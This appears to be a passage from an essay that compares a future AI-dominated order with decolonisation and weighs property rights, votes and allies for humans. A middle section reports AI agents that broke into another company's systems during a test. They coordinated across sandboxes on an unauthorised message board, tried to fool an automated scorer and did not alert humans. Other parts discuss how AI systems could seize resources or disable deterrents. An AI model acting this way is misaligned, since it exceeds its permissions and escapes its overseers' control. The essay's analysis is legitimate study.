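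The scheme also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that AI systems might hire people even after surpassing them at every task. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because people do not use up chips. But people do use energy, and they accept that if energy were the scarce resource, the system would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and let humans "starve in the dark". It would then want humans to stop using something valuable, which is roughly what settlers wanted from Indigenous peoples.

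In a footnote they mention a last resort, a "dead hand" that would destroy resources AI systems value if those systems took over. The systems would then certainly lose something by excluding humans. But people would have to live with the risk of setting it off by accident, and a system capable of taking over might also be able to disable it first.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, since one of their measures is to restrict AI ownership of assets. The two papers are mostly about different dangers. Owning property may give an AI system less reason to attack people while also helping AI systems as a group acquire more of the economy. A peaceful market in which the human share keeps shrinking is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

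*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to avoid part of the dilemma by arguing that AI systems could have rights while humans kept the power to shut down a dangerous one, subject to due process. This would leave humans with a strong sanction for as long as they could do without the system. A city whose hospitals and power grid ran on an AI system could not easily switch it off.

### Allies and divided rivals

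Egypt could turn to Moscow in the 1950s because the Soviet Union was powerful and stood outside the Western camp. No powerful human state would stand outside an AI-dominated order, so humans would have to find an ally among the AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and could keep up with the competition that is displacing humans. Developers can start now, while they still control how the systems learn. But people who needed a delegate because events had become too fast or complicated for them would also struggle to check what it was doing. Gandhi and Nehru, by contrast, could study law in London and then argue for themselves.

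The Soviet Union showed that an ally does not have to be devoted to the people it helps. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems with property rights and legal personhood. If one of them tried to seize control, it would threaten the others as well as humans, so the others would have an immediate interest in stopping it.

Such a contest would require AI systems with different interests, much like Bull's fourth cause, the divisions among the major powers. Rival companies and governments now control the leading systems, so no single one can dictate to everyone else. But rivalry also speeds up the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a government afraid of falling behind its neighbours will hand more decisions to machines. Rivals can also agree to share what they take. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European powers set rules for claiming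 African territory without any African ruler taking part.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about how readily AI agents act together. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the testing organisation METR based on six days of work at OpenAI, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 agents used the board, each running in a separate sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, a handful of agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

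The incident shows that keeping agents in separate environments does not ensure they act independently. It is much weaker evidence about whether systems from rival companies would combine against people. These agents all worked for one company on the same kind of test, and they were mostly trying to fool its automated scorer. They were more like officials of one empire than rival empires. Humans who hoped to play AI systems off against each other would need systems with different makers, training and goals, and a market dominated by one or two models might not provide them.

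### A forum whose rules count

Third World states gained from their majority at the United Nations because Western governments had founded the organisation and cared, at least somewhat, about how they looked there. Humans now control every legislature and court, and they are writing the first rules for AI. This makes them more like the Western powers than the colonies. Those powers drafted most of the UN Charter in 1945 and later lost control of the General Assembly. Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control less visibly, if AI systems draft and interpret so much of the law that people can't follow it without AI help.

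Bull's "prestige of numbers" would count for much less, because an operator with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that granting rights to AI systems risks creating something like a new nation-state whose population grows exponentially and soon outnumbers humans. If every copy had a vote, the world's eight billion people could become a small minority of voters.

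The simplest solution is to give AI systems no vote. Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AI could be largely a struggle over public money and would do little for human safety, though they also see that systems with no political influence might lose their property to heavy taxes. But in an AI-dominated order, a human-only vote would be a privilege of the weaker and perhaps smaller group that the stronger group would have to respect. French Algeria had a similar arrangement from 1947, when a mostly European electorate chose half its assembly and the far larger Muslim electorate chose the other half. The resemblance is troubling only if AI systems have interests that matter morally, and nobody yet knows how to establish whether they do.

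Humans might appeal to shared values instead, as Third World leaders did when they spoke as suppliants and quoted Western charters. This works only if the listener holds those values or needs the good opinion of someone who does. *Against Coercion* is hopeful because it expects future AI systems to respond to reasons and to have learned from the whole record of human culture and history. Such systems would certainly know the charters, but the same record contains the arguments for slavery, and a system could predict very well what people would call unjust without being motivated by it. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly notes that intelligence does not guarantee ethical behaviour in AI systems any more than in people.

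Humans can try to shape the values of AI systems before having to appeal to those values. No colonised people had this advantage; Indian nationalists, for example, had no say in Churchill's education. If developers learned how to give AI systems a lasting concern for people, the appeal to shared values would be much stronger than it was in 1945, and the systems might be less inclined to dominate anyone. Salib and Goldstein write that nobody yet knows how to instil such concern reliably.

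Humans could also set a precedent while they are the stronger side. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* expresses the hope that principles from human rights law could settle conflicts between people and AI systems. People who had given AI systems a fair hearing could later ask for the same treatment. But a precedent restrains only those who care about being consistent, and the Western governments that rejected racial equality in 1919 while promoting self-determination in Europe cared little about that.

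### Which of the five demands carry over

The demand to end colonial rule carries over most directly. People might want to govern themselves even if AI systems would govern them better. AI systems, or people speaking for them, could revive the colonial argument that a people is not ready to govern itself, and with more truth than the colonial powers had. But people could still answer, in line with Resolution 1514, that a people's right to independence does not depend on its preparedness.

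The demand for economic justice also has a clear counterpart. If most income went to AI systems or their owners, everyone else would have to claim a share because they needed it. The Third World got little this way, even though it had oil and copper to withhold. Even if people succeeded, Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which distributes AI-generated wealth gains power over the citizens who depend on it. People would therefore need to be sure they could control the state before relying on it for an income.

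The demand for equal sovereignty would still apply in part, as long as human states survive. AI-run companies might insist on settling every dispute in their own automated tribunals, and a government would then want its own courts to have jurisdiction, as Japan did in the 1890s. But Japan was asking other states to treat it as they treated each other. AI systems might have no territory or government, and a human state then couldn't claim equal status with them as a fellow state.

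The demand for cultural liberation fits less well. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists can now make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Human culture might likewise flourish while losing influence. But Indigenous peoples can look back to traditions older than European rule. AI systems learned from human writing, so people who wanted to free their culture from AI influence would struggle to say which parts were foreign.

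The struggle for racial equality has no close counterpart in this scenario. Its supporters could show that claims about differences in ability between races were false, whereas humans and AI systems would differ greatly in ability. Humans would have to argue that their interests count regardless of what they can do. This is a good argument, and many opponents of racism made it too, but an AI system with interests of its own could use it just as well to ask humans for equal treatment.
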